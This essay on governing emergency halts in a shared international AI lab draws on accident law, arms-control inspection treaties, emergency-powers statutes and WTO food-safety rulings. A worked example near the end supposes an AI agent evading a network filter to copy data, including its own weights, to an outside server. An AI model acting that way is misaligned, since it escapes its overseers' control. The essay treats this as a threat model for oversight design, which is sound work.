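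## Should a halt be screened first or judged afterwards?

A shared lab can check a member's grounds for a halt before the chips stop, or let them stop at once and penalise the member later if the grounds were a pretext. Judging afterwards is usually better, because it doesn't delay an emergency stop and gives the reviewers time to gather evidence. But the reviewers must be reasonably good at telling pretexts from honest halts, or a penalty strong enough to deter pretexts will also deter honest halts. A lab that doubts its reviewers could also let the other members cancel a halt within hours if nearly all of them agree.

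### What accident law suggests

Governments face a similar choice over dangerous activities: they can set safety rules in advance or let victims sue after an accident. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compares the two approaches on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the people who create it could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. In a shared lab, the harmful act would be ordering a halt, and the harm would be the idle time.

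One reason to judge a halt afterwards is that reviewers may have more evidence by then. The halting member knows its own motive, but in the first hour the reviewers know little beyond its report and the lab's logs. A few weeks later, they may have repeated the worrying test on a saved copy of the model. They may also have learned whether the member asked for a concession, or whether its national lab released a competing model in the meantime.

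A 14-day halt costs the nine-member lab $140 million. Most governments could afford to pay that, although no court could easily make them. If a screen blocked a halt and the danger proved catastrophic, nobody could pay for the damage. Ability to pay is therefore a reason to check training runs strictly in advance and to avoid strict checks on halt orders.

Shavell (1983) notes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that some people who cause harm never face a lawsuit, for example because the harm is hard to trace or is spread across many victims. A halt is easy to trace, but the other members might be reluctant to accuse an ally of lying, so the lab should review every halt automatically instead of waiting for a complaint.

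Lawsuits can also be cheaper than regulation because they arise only after something has gone wrong. A shared lab would save little this way, because every halt does some harm and may need a review. And a $1 million review would add less than 1% to the cost of a 14-day halt, so the cost of reviews shouldn't decide whether halts are screened first or judged afterwards.

Shavell's 1983 model supports combining the two methods. A regulator who doesn't know how much harm each party could do has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. The threat of a lawsuit gives the more dangerous parties a reason to take extra care, so the regulator can lower the standard. The combination has no advantage over regulation alone if parties rarely face a lawsuit or can pay for only a small part of the harm.

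For a shared lab, that suggests a very light check before the halt and a careful judgment after it. Someone could confirm within minutes that an authorised official had signed the order, and that it named a training run and a danger. The check would catch forgeries and clerical mistakes, but few lies. Those would be left to the later judgment, where the comparison with accident law is weakest, because Shavell assumes a state that can collect damages and a group of governments may have nobody with that power.

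### When a penalty works

Suppose a member gains g from a pretextual halt, after subtracting its own share of the idle time. With probability p, the review panel judges such a halt abusive and imposes a penalty f. The member then expects to lose p × f, so the halt is unprofitable only if f is greater than g/p.

Now suppose an honest member has found a possible danger. A justified halt is worth v to that member, and the panel mistakenly judges it abusive with probability h. The member will halt only if v is greater than h × f, so the penalty has to stay below v/h. A workable penalty must satisfy both conditions:

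g/p < f < v/h

Such a penalty exists only if p/h is greater than g/v. Here p/h is the rate at which the panel condemns pretexts divided by the rate at which it condemns honest halts, and g/v is the gain from a pretext divided by the value of an honest halt.

The first half of the condition is familiar from accident law. Shavell (2008) shows in *Liability for Accidents* that if injurers pay for only half of the harm they cause, damages should be twice the harm. He also warns that when courts make mistakes about who was careless, high damages can make people too careful. A member who is too careful about halting lets a dangerous run continue.

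The danger from the previous section would do $100 billion of damage if it were real. The small member thinks there is a 1% chance that it is, and would bear 3% of the damage. A halt to prevent it would be worth $30 million to the member on average, or about $26 million after subtracting its share of the idle time. Suppose a pretextual halt would gain the same member $50 million by delaying a competitor.

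If the panel condemned 60% of pretexts and 10% of honest halts, any penalty between about $83 million and $258 million would deter the pretext without deterring the honest halt. If it condemned 40% of pretexts and 25% of honest halts, no penalty would achieve this, because deterring the pretext would take more than $125 million and anything above about $103 million would deter the honest halt.

A harsher penalty can't solve this problem, because it raises the expected loss for honest and dishonest members in the same proportion. The panel has to become more accurate, for example by demanding stronger proof of abuse. Suppose the less accurate panel did this and then condemned 20% of pretexts and 5% of honest halts. It would catch half as many liars as before, but penalties between $250 million and about $516 million would now work because it would condemn fewer honest members.

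The condition is easier to meet when the evidence of danger is strong. If the small member thought there was a 10% chance of the same damage, a halt would be worth about $296 million to it, and even the less accurate panel could set any penalty from $125 million to nearly $1.2 billion. So a penalty is most likely to deter halts based on thin evidence, which are hard to do without because the first signs of a new danger are often weak.

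A halt is also worth less to a member that expects somebody else to order it. With nine members, each might wait for another to risk the penalty. The halt would be worth just as much to the whole lab, but v would fall for every member.

These calculations treat governments as if they weighed only money and probabilities. A government the panel finds to have lied would also lose some of its partners' trust, which adds to the penalty. An honest government would suffer the same loss if the panel wrongly found against it.

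Judging halts more accurately can have drawbacks. The law professors Baker and Malani argue that when courts are perfectly accurate, every maker of a dangerous product settles before trial. The public then learns nothing from trials about which products are dangerous, and buyers fail to take precautions. Similarly, a lab member that expected to lose might admit fault privately and pay, and the other members might never learn how it had misled them. The lab could prevent this by sharing the findings with all members even when the halting member agrees to pay.

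### Two treaties on inspections

Arms control treaties have tried both approaches. They let one state request an inspection on another's territory, and a state could abuse that right to spy on a rival or embarrass it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* encourages states to try to settle their doubts by consulting each other first, but they may request a challenge inspection without doing so. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to block it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. After the inspection, the council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, whether it should bear some of the cost.

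The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), which bans all nuclear explosions, requires approval before an inspection. A state must base its request on data from the treaty's monitoring network, its own technical intelligence, or both. The head of the treaty's secretariat sends the request to the accused state within six hours and, after checking that it is complete, to all members within 24 hours. The accused state has up to 72 hours to explain itself. The 51-member Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and approval requires at least 30 votes. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may vote.

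If the council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, or ends an inspection for that reason, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council. After a completed inspection, the council must also address any concern that the requesting state abused its right.

The two treaties treat inaction in opposite ways. A council member that abstains, or whose capital has not sent instructions in time, in effect opposes a test-ban inspection but supports a chemical weapons inspection. Twenty-two members can defeat a test-ban request by doing nothing, while 11 inactive members are enough to let a chemical weapons inspection proceed. This difference matters a great deal when governments have to decide overnight.

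Strict rules on evidence can also favour some members over others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a commentary on the test-ban treaty from the American side, describes a dispute over whether information from national technical means, such as reconnaissance satellites, could be grounds for an inspection. Some negotiators wanted to exclude it because they feared that states with better technology would use it in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted on allowing it and prevailed. In a shared lab, a screen that demanded detailed technical evidence would similarly favour the members with the best AI experts.

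Both treaties govern requests to inspect, whereas a halt is an order to stop. Test-ban inspectors must try to minimise interference with normal operations, so an unfounded inspection may embarrass the other state and expose some of its secrets but interrupt little of its work. An unfounded halt stops the run completely. Delay also matters less for a test-ban inspection, because the inspectors are looking for signs of an explosion that has already happened. They may lose some evidence by waiting four days, but a dangerous training run would continue during that time. The 96-hour vote is therefore a poor model for approving halts.

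### Little evidence from practice

No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it came into force in 1997. States cannot yet request inspections under the test-ban treaty, because it will not come into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

There have been suspected violations despite the lack of challenge inspections. The International Peace Institute (2017) says that the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention, set up a separate Fact-Finding Mission to investigate alleged chemical attacks in Syria. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible, whereas an investigation under Article IX would have examined whether a member state had used a chemical weapon.

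States may have avoided challenge inspections because they feared retaliation, or because an inspection that found nothing would have embarrassed them. They may also have found quieter methods more useful. The threat of an inspection may even have deterred some violations. Any of these could explain why the inspections went unused, so the lack of use doesn't show that the penalty for abuse works.

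It does show that a right that is easy to invoke need not produce many frivolous requests. But this is only mild reassurance, because a state gains much less from a needless inspection than the small member might gain from delaying a rival's AI model. The council has also never had to decide what counts as an abusive request, or to gather three-quarters of its votes in 12 hours, so a lab that copied these rules would be relying on untested ones.

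### Stopping first and voting within hours

A shared lab could combine an immediate stop with a fast vote. The chips would stop as soon as a member ordered a halt, and a large majority of the other members could restart them within, say, 12 hours. If too few voted to restart them, the halt would continue until its expiry date.

The test-ban treaty has a slower version of this rule. Inspectors send the council a progress report within 25 days of its approving an inspection. The inspection then continues unless a majority of the council votes within 72 hours to end it. So even a treaty that requires advance approval puts the burden on the objectors once an inspection has begun.

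If the nine-member lab cancelled a pretextual halt after 12 hours, it would lose $5 million instead of $140 million. The halting member would gain half a day for its national laboratory instead of two weeks. An honest member could still stop the lab immediately and use the 12 hours to show the others what it had found.

The size of the required majority matters a great deal. Suppose the eight other members vote independently, and each has a 50% chance of being convinced when the danger is real and a 20% chance of being convinced by a pretext. The table compares three rules.

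| Rule | Real dangers for which the vote prevents or ends the halt | Pretexts that survive the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Five of the other eight must approve before the chips stop | 64% | 1% |
| The chips stop at once, and five of the other eight can cancel | 36% | 6% |
| The chips stop at once, and seven of the other eight can cancel | 4% | 50% |

Advance approval would block almost every pretext, but also nearly two-thirds of the necessary halts. Requiring seven votes to cancel a halt would protect nearly all the necessary ones but let half of the pretexts through. Since missing a necessary halt could do far more harm than allowing a pretext, the seven-vote rule seems the best of the three. A later penalty would then have to deter the pretexts that the vote wouldn't cancel.

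In a real vote, the members' mistakes would not be fully independent, so the lab might cancel necessary halts more often than 4% of the time. The eight other members would also share nearly all the cost of the idle chips, which gives them a reason to disbelieve the warning. A powerful member could press its allies to vote for a restart. On the other hand, a member abusing its right could protect its halt by persuading just two others to abstain.

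The lab could reduce the risk of cancelling a necessary halt by borrowing the narrow grounds in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members could vote to cancel only if the order was frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the purpose of the halt right, not just because they thought the danger unlikely. No court would enforce this distinction overnight, but requiring members to state their grounds in writing might make it harder for them to vote for a restart just to save money.

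A cancelled halt should not automatically lead to a penalty. Eight governments with 12 hours to decide would sometimes mistake an honest halt for an abusive one, and with an automatic penalty each of those mistakes would raise h. The governments only have to vote on whether the chips should stay idle, so the panel can take several more weeks to decide whether the member lied.

If the panel finds that a member abused its halt right, suspending that right for a period may be more practical than a fine that the member refuses to pay. The test-ban treaty allows the same penalty for the right to request inspections. If each of the nine members independently has an even chance of noticing a danger, suspending one raises the chance that nobody notices it from about one in 500 to one in 250. The risk is still small unless the suspended member has the best experts.

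## How do halts that lapse without a confirming vote work?

If halts lapse without a confirming vote, a member can still stop the lab immediately in an emergency, but no member alone can keep it idle for months. The rule does little to deter a member that needs only a short delay, because the chips have already stood idle by the time anybody votes.

In the nine-member lab, the small member could order a halt that stops the chips at once. Over the next 14 days, the other members would examine the reasons for the halt while engineers tested the last saved copy of the model. The other eight would then vote. If at least three supported the halt, it would continue for another fixed period. Otherwise, training would resume, and no member could halt the run alone over the same facts.

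A halt of this kind ends after two weeks unless the others vote to confirm it, because by then they should know enough to support it if it is justified. This differs from the 12-hour vote in the previous section, where a halt continues if nobody acts.

### The thirty-day rule in MIRI's draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an AI treaty that includes a lapsing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence until it is safe, published the paper in November 2025. The draft treaty creates an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General.

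If inaction poses a security risk, Article III lets the Director-General immediately change the amount of computation allowed in a training run, the size of the chip clusters that states must monitor, and the boundaries of restricted research. For example, the draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and the Director-General could lower that limit the same day if a new algorithm made smaller runs dangerous. The change would last thirty days and then need the Council's approval, which any Council member could veto.

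MIRI gives this power to a technical official, the Director-General, so that the coalition can react quickly while the states still make the final decision. The Director-General has no rival laboratory to protect. The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall one it distrusts. A shared lab can't recall a member state, so its lapse rule has to guard against bad faith as well as bad judgment.

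The veto would not suit a shared lab either. Two Council members may well agree on a necessary change, but if each of eight members independently had a 60% chance of supporting a justified halt, all eight would support it less than 2% of the time.

Other powers in MIRI's draft resemble a halt more closely and do not expire. Article IV lets the technical body pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities or behaviour until it considers the run safe, although a Council member could presumably veto the pause. It also requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve any run above 10^22 operations before it starts. Either side can withhold approval without giving reasons, and the article sets no deadline. A state that wanted to delay a rival would therefore use its inspectors rather than the thirty-day rule.

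### How long before the vote?

Time limits on powers that someone can use first and justify later vary widely. A temporary restraining order that a US federal judge issues without notice to the other side expires within 14 days, though the judge can extend it once for the same period for good cause. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to use military force without Congress's authorisation, plus up to 30 more to withdraw safely.

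The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets British ministers make emergency regulations without asking Parliament first, but the regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve. Even approved regulations lapse 30 days after ministers make them.

A shared lab could borrow this arrangement. If the members voted by day 7 and a confirmed halt could run until day 30, an unconfirmed halt would cost $70 million instead of $140 million. Supporters of an honest halt would also have three weeks to investigate before they had to win another vote. But the lab's clock should start when the chips stop, so the halting member can't gain time by filing its papers late.

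An even shorter period would save more money, but the members would have to vote on weaker evidence. The danger in the previous section has a 1% chance of being real and would then do $100 billion of damage. Each extra day of investigation costs $10 million, which is worth spending if it raises the chance that members confirm the halt when the danger is real by about one percentage point. In the first few days it probably would, because engineers could repeat the worrying test. By the third week, I would guess the gain is often smaller.

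### Who must act when time runs out

An expiry date doesn't restrain the person who used a power if that person can also renew it. Under the US National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president gives notice that it will continue. According to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, presidents had declared 91 emergencies by June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that more than half were still in effect in February. Presidents have kept the one over Iran in effect since 1979.

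Two lapses on the Brennan Center list had little to do with restraint. One emergency, over Iran, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. Another, over Russian uranium, expired in 2013, but a newer emergency already protected the same property.

Congress was supposed to provide an outside check. At first, a simple majority in each chamber could end an emergency without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that ending an emergency this way was unconstitutional. The president can now veto a resolution to end an emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto. Congress has effectively ended only one emergency, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the American watchdog group POGO. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to build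 a border wall, and he vetoed both resolutions.

A rule that lets a measure stand unless someone rejects it can be almost as weak even without a veto. Many British regulations work this way, and the House of Commons has rejected only six since 1946, according to the Hansard Society's *End of session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process*. The last was in 1979.

These figures are better evidence about legislatures than about shared labs. A British government usually controls a majority of the Commons, and many members of Congress belong to the president's party. In a shared lab, the small member has one vote out of nine, and the members voting on its halt pay nearly all of the cost. They would be much more eager to end a halt than legislators are to end an emergency, so the danger may be that the limit ends justified halts too.

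The stricter British rule has never been tested in practice. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027 Call for Views* (2026) says that no government has used the emergency powers in the 2004 Act, because governments typically rely on laws written for particular sectors. Ministers did not use the powers during the Covid-19 pandemic either, and the Centre for Governance and Scrutiny's *Statutory instruments, the Covid Act and the importance of pre-decision scrutiny* argues that they chose other laws deliberately to avoid the Act's scrutiny. Of the 582 coronavirus regulations that the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Statutory Instruments Dashboard* counted by March 2022, 417 stood unless Parliament rejected them, and only 118 took effect at once and then needed approval to remain law.

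The War Powers Resolution has a similar weakness. In 2011 President Obama kept American forces in the Libya campaign beyond 60 days without authorisation from Congress. His administration argued that their limited role did not amount to "hostilities", so the deadline did not apply. A member of a shared lab could likewise avoid the deadline by withdrawing its computers instead of calling a halt, so the lapse should apply to anything a member does that stops the run, whatever the member calls it.

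### Stopping a second halt over the same facts

Unless the rules bar repeat halts, a member could order a new halt on the day the old one lapsed. In the 1970s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission could suspend trading in a share for up to ten days without a hearing. It similarly kept one company's shares suspended for over a year by issuing consecutive ten-day orders, as the US Supreme Court recounted in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978). A year of consecutive halts would cost the nine-member lab $3.65 billion, of which the small member would pay about $110 million.

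The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission needed new circumstances for each further trading suspension. The Commission had argued that it needed more time to inform investors about market manipulation. The Court replied that the Commission could publish what it knew after ten days and let investors judge. Similarly, a member of a shared lab whose halt has run out could show the other members its evidence and ask for their votes.

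Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but was less sure of the reasoning, because he thought Congress had known about the practice and accepted it. A lab can avoid that argument by writing the bar into its charter. British law has no such bar, so ministers can make new emergency regulations when the old ones lapse, although Parliament has to approve each set. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 25* (2004) records an amendment proposed that year that would have limited a series of regulations to 90 days and forbidden new ones for the same emergency, but the Act contains no such limit.

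In the United States, Representative Chip Roy's bill, the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The president could not then declare another over "the same circumstances" during that term.

The same circumstances are harder to define for a training run because the model keeps changing. Three weeks after a halt lapses, a member can truthfully say that it is worried about a different model. A new stated reason is not enough to show that circumstances have changed either. In the trading case, according to an earlier appeal in *Sloan v. S.E.C.*, a first series of suspensions ended in January 1975 and a second began three months later, supposedly so that investors could learn about action by Canadian regulators. The appeal court found the record on this unclear.

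A better rule would allow another halt only on evidence that the other members did not have when they voted. If the first halt was over a test result, the same score on a later copy of the model would not justify a second halt, but a markedly worse score would. The rule would also have to apply to every member, or an ally of whoever ordered the first halt could order the next one on the same test result.

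Nobody can decide in the middle of an emergency whether evidence is new, so the chips could still stop, but for only 24 hours unless three other members agreed that the evidence was new. A false claim would then cost the lab $10 million. Because the first vote may have been wrong, the bar on halting over old facts should apply only to a member acting alone, and three members together should be able to halt the run at any time.

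### How many votes?

Suppose that the other eight members vote independently, and that each supports a justified halt with a probability of 0.6 and a pretext with a probability of 0.1. These are invented numbers, but they assume that members judge better after two weeks than they did in the 12-hour vote. If each member votes yes with probability p, the chance of getting at least k votes is the sum, for every i from k to 8, of

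C(8, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(8 − i)

where C(8, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of eight.

| Votes needed from the other eight | Justified halts confirmed | Pretexts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 19% |
| 3 | 95% | 4% |
| 4 | 83% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 59% | 0.04% |

The halting member should not vote on its own halt. If its vote counted towards the three needed to confirm, it would need only two others, and 19% of pretextual halts would survive instead of 4%.

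Requiring five votes, a majority, to confirm a halt would end two in five justified halts. Suppose a confirmed halt lasts another 14 days and costs another $140 million. Raising the threshold from three votes to five would save about $5 million per pretext on average, but it would end 36 more of every hundred justified halts. If pretexts and real dangers were equally common, five votes would be better only for dangers that would do less than about $155 million of damage. Even with a hundred pretexts for every real danger, three votes would be better for any danger that would do more than about $1.6 billion of damage.

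Honest false alarms somewhat weaken the case for a threshold of three votes. If each member had a 30% chance of voting to confirm a false alarm, the lab would confirm 45% of them with a threshold of three and only 6% with a threshold of five. A lab with very unreliable tests might prefer a threshold of four.

Governments are also unlikely to vote independently. Suppose five of the eight always vote together, with the same probabilities as before, while the other three vote independently. A threshold of three then confirms only 69% of justified halts, and it confirms 10% of pretexts. Raising the threshold to five doesn't help, because those five can still confirm a pretext by themselves.

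A few loyal allies could do more damage. If two members support the small member whatever the evidence, a halt it calls on a pretext needs only one more vote from the remaining six, which it gets 47% of the time. A threshold of four votes would reduce that to 11%. The lab could also require at least one supporting vote from outside the halting member's usual allies, but the members would have to agree in advance on who those allies were.

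When the other members all lack the same information, the main effect is that justified halts lapse. Suppose that in a quarter of real cases only the halting member understands the danger, so its halt looks no better than a pretext to everyone else. Members would then confirm 72% of justified halts under a three-vote threshold, instead of 95%, and only 79% even under a two-vote threshold. Changing the number of votes required would help little. Voters need better information, such as findings from independent experts.

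### Short halts and slow evidence

A member that wants a brief delay may not care whether it loses the vote. If its national lab needs only two more weeks, it can let a 14-day halt lapse without arguing its case. Holding the vote on day 7 would halve the delay, but a well-timed seven-day halt can still do a lot of harm. If the shared lab had rented extra chips for that week and couldn't get more for another month, the halt might delay the run by five weeks. Because a lapse only limits the length of a pretextual halt, deterring one requires a penalty afterwards or a limit on how many halts a member can order.

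A halt can also lapse before an honest member has gathered the evidence to support it. OpenAI's engineers saw the agent traffic in May 2026, but the company did not understand it until July. In a shared lab, a 14-day halt over similar traffic would have lapsed weeks before anyone could explain the traffic.

The lab could word the vote to ask whether the concern still needs investigation, rather than whether the halting member has proved the danger. Members could then extend the halt without accepting that the model was unsafe. The lab might allow only one such extension, as with an American restraining order, since a dishonest member could always ask for more time.

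Members could also allow part of the work to resume. Under Roy's bill, Congress could approve an emergency but reject individual powers that the president wanted to use. A shared lab might let training continue but keep the model off every network until engineers had explained the traffic. That would cost far less than two more idle weeks, and members who would vote against a full extension might accept it. Resuming training would not be safe if the training itself were the danger.

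The clock should also stop if the members cannot vote. Under the bill, if an attack or another emergency physically prevents Congress from meeting, the 30 days begin only when it next convenes. If an AI system disrupted communications between the nine capitals, a halt with an ordinary deadline could expire because nobody could confirm it, and the run would restart during the emergency.

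## Can food-safety trade rules show how to justify a halt?

Before members vote on whether to extend a halt, they need to know what the halting member fears, what evidence it has and what would settle the matter. Since 1995, governments that block food imports on health grounds have had to give similar explanations, and the rules they follow are a good template for a one-page justification. The rules are a poor model for resolving disputes, though, because cases take years and the losing state doesn't pay for harm it has already done.

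### Health rules that may hide protectionism

A country that wants to shield its fruit growers from competition can claim that foreign fruit carries pests, and the claim may be true. The Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), is meant to permit honest health measures and block dishonest ones. Victor explains in *Risk Management and the World Trading System* that the agreement encourages countries to follow international standards but lets them be stricter if they rely on a scientific risk assessment and treat comparable risks alike.

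Article 2.2 allows a health measure only as far as it is necessary, and forbids a country to maintain one "without sufficient scientific evidence". Under Article 5.1, the country must base the measure on a risk assessment, but it can rely on one carried out by another country or an international body. Article 5.5 bars a country from demanding much more safety in one situation than in a comparable one if the difference is arbitrary and leads to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

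Article 5.5 comes closest to a test for pretexts. Australia banned uncooked Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases, while allowing in bait herring and live ornamental fish that posed at least as great a risk. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade.

A shared lab could make the same comparison. Suppose the small member in the nine-state example halts the shared run over a test result, but its own national laboratory kept training after a similar result last month. That would be good evidence that the halt was a pretext, but not proof, because the shared model might be more capable and therefore more dangerous. The other members would also need access to the national laboratory's records, which a government with something to hide would be reluctant to grant.

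### What evidence a government needs

The European Communities, now the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against it. The studies behind the ban showed that the hormones carried a general risk of cancer, but did not assess the residues in meat from treated cattle.

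Although the Europeans lost, the ruling left governments considerable room to be cautious. A government can act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources", even if most scientists disagree. The risk doesn't have to reach a minimum size. Judges should also bear in mind that responsible governments tend to be cautious when the damage could be irreversible.

However, a government cannot rely on the theoretical uncertainty that remains because science never proves anything completely safe. It also can't avoid a risk assessment by appealing to precaution in general. In a shared lab, these rules would let one worried member halt a run that the other eight considered safe, if a credible expert supported its concern. The member could not justify the halt just by saying that nobody can prove the model is safe, since that is true of every advanced model.

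The panel that first heard the hormones case had also wanted evidence that European officials took the studies into account when they adopted the ban. The Appellate Body disagreed, holding that the risk assessment had to objectively support the ban, regardless of what the officials had considered.

That is a sensible way to decide whether a halt should continue. If the small member halts a run to help its own laboratory and the danger turns out to be real, the chips should still stay idle. But it is a bad way to decide whether to penalise the member, because a government with a dishonest motive and a good excuse would always escape a penalty. It would also penalise an honest government that explained itself badly.

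Two later rulings dealt with how closely judges may examine a government's science. In *Japan–Apples* (2003), Japan argued that judges should give its own reading of the evidence priority over that of independent experts. The WTO's Appellate Body refused, because judges must assess the facts objectively. But in *Continued Suspension* (2008), a later dispute over the hormones ban, it said judges should check only that the science comes from a qualified and respected source, that the reasoning is coherent and objective, and that the conclusions support the measure. They should not carry out their own risk assessment and then ask whether the government reached the same answer.

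The 2008 approach suits a halt better than ruling on who is right. Experts may still disagree after a week about whether a model is dangerous, but they can probably agree on whether the halting member's argument makes sense.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Most emergency halts would resemble a provisional measure under Article 5.7. A country may adopt such a measure when the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as it bases the measure on the information it has. To keep the measure in place, the country must seek the information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time. In *Japan–Agricultural Products II* (1999), the WTO's Appellate Body confirmed that a measure must meet all four conditions.

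To keep out the codling moth, a fruit pest, Japan made exporters prove that their treatment killed the moth on each variety of a fruit, even if the treatment already worked on other varieties. Japan had collected some information since adopting the rule, but none on whether the variety affected how well the treatment worked. Such information would have been relatively easy to get, so Japan had also failed to review its rule within a reasonable time.

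A member of a shared lab could stall in the same way. Suppose it halts a run because of suspicious network traffic, then asks for a month-long audit of how the lab hires its engineers. The audit may be worthwhile, but it won't show what the traffic was. Any test the member uses to justify more idle time should be able to change the decision to halt.

*Japan–Apples* concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Among other restrictions on American apples, Japan refused fruit from any orchard if inspectors found the disease within 500 metres of it. Japan argued that Article 5.7 should cover questions that scientists had studied for a long time without fully resolving. The Appellate Body replied that insufficient evidence and scientific uncertainty are "not interchangeable". Evidence is insufficient if it doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk. About 200 years of studies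 and practical experience with fire blight indicated that the risk from apples was negligible.

The distinction would restrain a lab member less than it restrained Japan. The Appellate Body accepted that evidence can be insufficient even after a lot of research, if the research hasn't produced reliable results. Much of the research on dangerous behaviour in AI models fits that description. Labs have no settled method for using a strange test result to estimate the chance of disaster, so a halting member could nearly always say that the evidence was insufficient. The main limits on abuse would therefore have to be the duties to run tests and review the halt.

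A government can also obstruct trade without adopting a measure it has to defend. Between 1999 and 2003, the European Communities approved no new genetically modified crops or foods, although they never formally announced a ban. In *EC–Biotech* (2006), a WTO panel found that this had caused undue delay in the approval procedures. In a shared lab, a member might answer each engineering report with a request for another. If the run can't restart while the requests are outstanding, the lab should count the delay as part of the halt.

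### Europe's higher bar for approved products

Article 54 of the European Union's Regulation 178/2002 lets a member state act alone against dangerous food. The state must first officially inform the European Commission, the EU's executive, that emergency measures are needed. If the Commission doesn't act, the state may adopt interim measures but must immediately tell the Commission and the other member states. Within 10 working days, the Commission must ask a committee of national representatives to consider extending, changing or ending the measures.

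Ten working days is about as long as a 14-day halt in the nine-member lab. But Article 54 sets no deadline for the EU's decision, and the state may keep its measures until then. The dispute behind *Fidenato and Others* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2017) is an example of this problem.

In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission to ban the cultivation of MON 810, a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised in 1998. The Commission replied in May that it saw no urgent need, but asked the European Food Safety Authority to examine Italy's evidence. Italy banned the maize in July, before the authority had reported. In September the authority reported that it had found no new scientific evidence to justify the ban. The Commission told the committee about Italy's ban but never gave it a draft decision to vote on.

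Italy later prosecuted three farmers for growing the maize, and they argued that the ban was unlawful. The Court ruled in September 2017, more than four years after Italy adopted the ban. A state may keep and even renew such a ban while there is no EU decision, although national courts can review whether it is lawful. A shared lab should instead let a halt end if the members fail to decide.

The Court also limited the grounds for a ban. EU food law generally allows provisional measures if an assessment has identified a possible harm and scientific uncertainty persists. But an emergency measure against an authorised genetically modified product requires an evident and serious risk. The state must support the measure with new evidence based on reliable data, and with a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allow. A purely hypothetical risk isn't enough, and the state can't use the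 precautionary principle to relax these conditions. Corcione (2018), in *Emergency Measures Against GMOs Between Harmonizing and De-harmonizing Trends*, sees the judgment as confirming the strict reading of earlier cases.

The Court set the higher bar because authorised products have already passed a safety assessment, whereas the general rule also covers products that nobody has assessed. A member's approval of a training run before it began is a weaker reason to require strong new evidence for a halt, because a model changes throughout training, while authorised maize stays much the same from year to year. The members may have approved the plan for the run, but they could not have assessed abilities that the model hadn't yet acquired.

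The higher bar makes more sense for a second halt over the same concern. The rule against repeat halts already requires new evidence, and the Court's test would also require that evidence to be reliable.

### A one-page justification

To apply these rules, the halting member would fill in a single page stating the hazard, how it could lead to harm, the evidence, what remains unknown, the tests that could settle the matter and a date for review. The chips would stop as soon as the member named the run and the danger, and the member would then have, say, 24 hours to complete the page.

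Suppose the lab's logs show that something in the training run has been contacting an unknown server, and the small member halts the run on 3 March. Here is an invented example of the page it might file.

| Line | What the halting member writes |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The model may be able to send data out of the lab without permission, including code or parts of its own weights. |
| Route to harm | An AI agent in the run gets around the network filter and copies data to the outside server. Someone uses the data to build a system that the lab can't control, or the agent uses the server to attack other computers. |
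| Evidence | The logs show 412 connections to one unapproved server between 02:10 and 05:40 today. They carried 1.8 gigabytes out of the lab. Engineers have found no scheduled task that explains them. The logs are attached. |
| What is unknown | We don't know what the data contained, whether an agent or faulty software opened the connections, or whether this has happened before. |
| Tests to be run | Engineers will trace the program that opened the connections (two days), search the past six weeks of logs for the same server (three days), and run the last saved copy on isolated machines with the same tasks (five days). If they trace the traffic to faulty software and find no sign that an agent caused it, we will withdraw the halt. |
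| Review date | 10 March, or earlier if the tests are finished. |

The hazard has to be specific because a general statement that AI agents can be dangerous would repeat the mistake in the hormones case. The member also has to identify the route to harm. In *Japan–Apples*, the Appellate Body explained that "risk of cancer" means little by itself, whereas the risk of cancer from smoking identifies a cause. Once the member names a cause, the others can check whether it was present.

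The member may include human error in its account of how the harm could happen. Japan was entitled to consider the danger that American exporters would send infected apples by mistake, because inspections are rarely perfect. But it had to prove the facts it relied on, and it had no evidence that such apples had ever reached Japan. A lab member could similarly argue that an engineer might misconfigure the network filter, but its case would be much stronger if it had logs of this happening.

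Breaking the route into steps also shows which test is most useful. Suppose the small member thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent caused the traffic, a 25% chance that the data would then be useful outside the lab, and a 20% chance that this would lead to a disaster. The chance of disaster is

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%.

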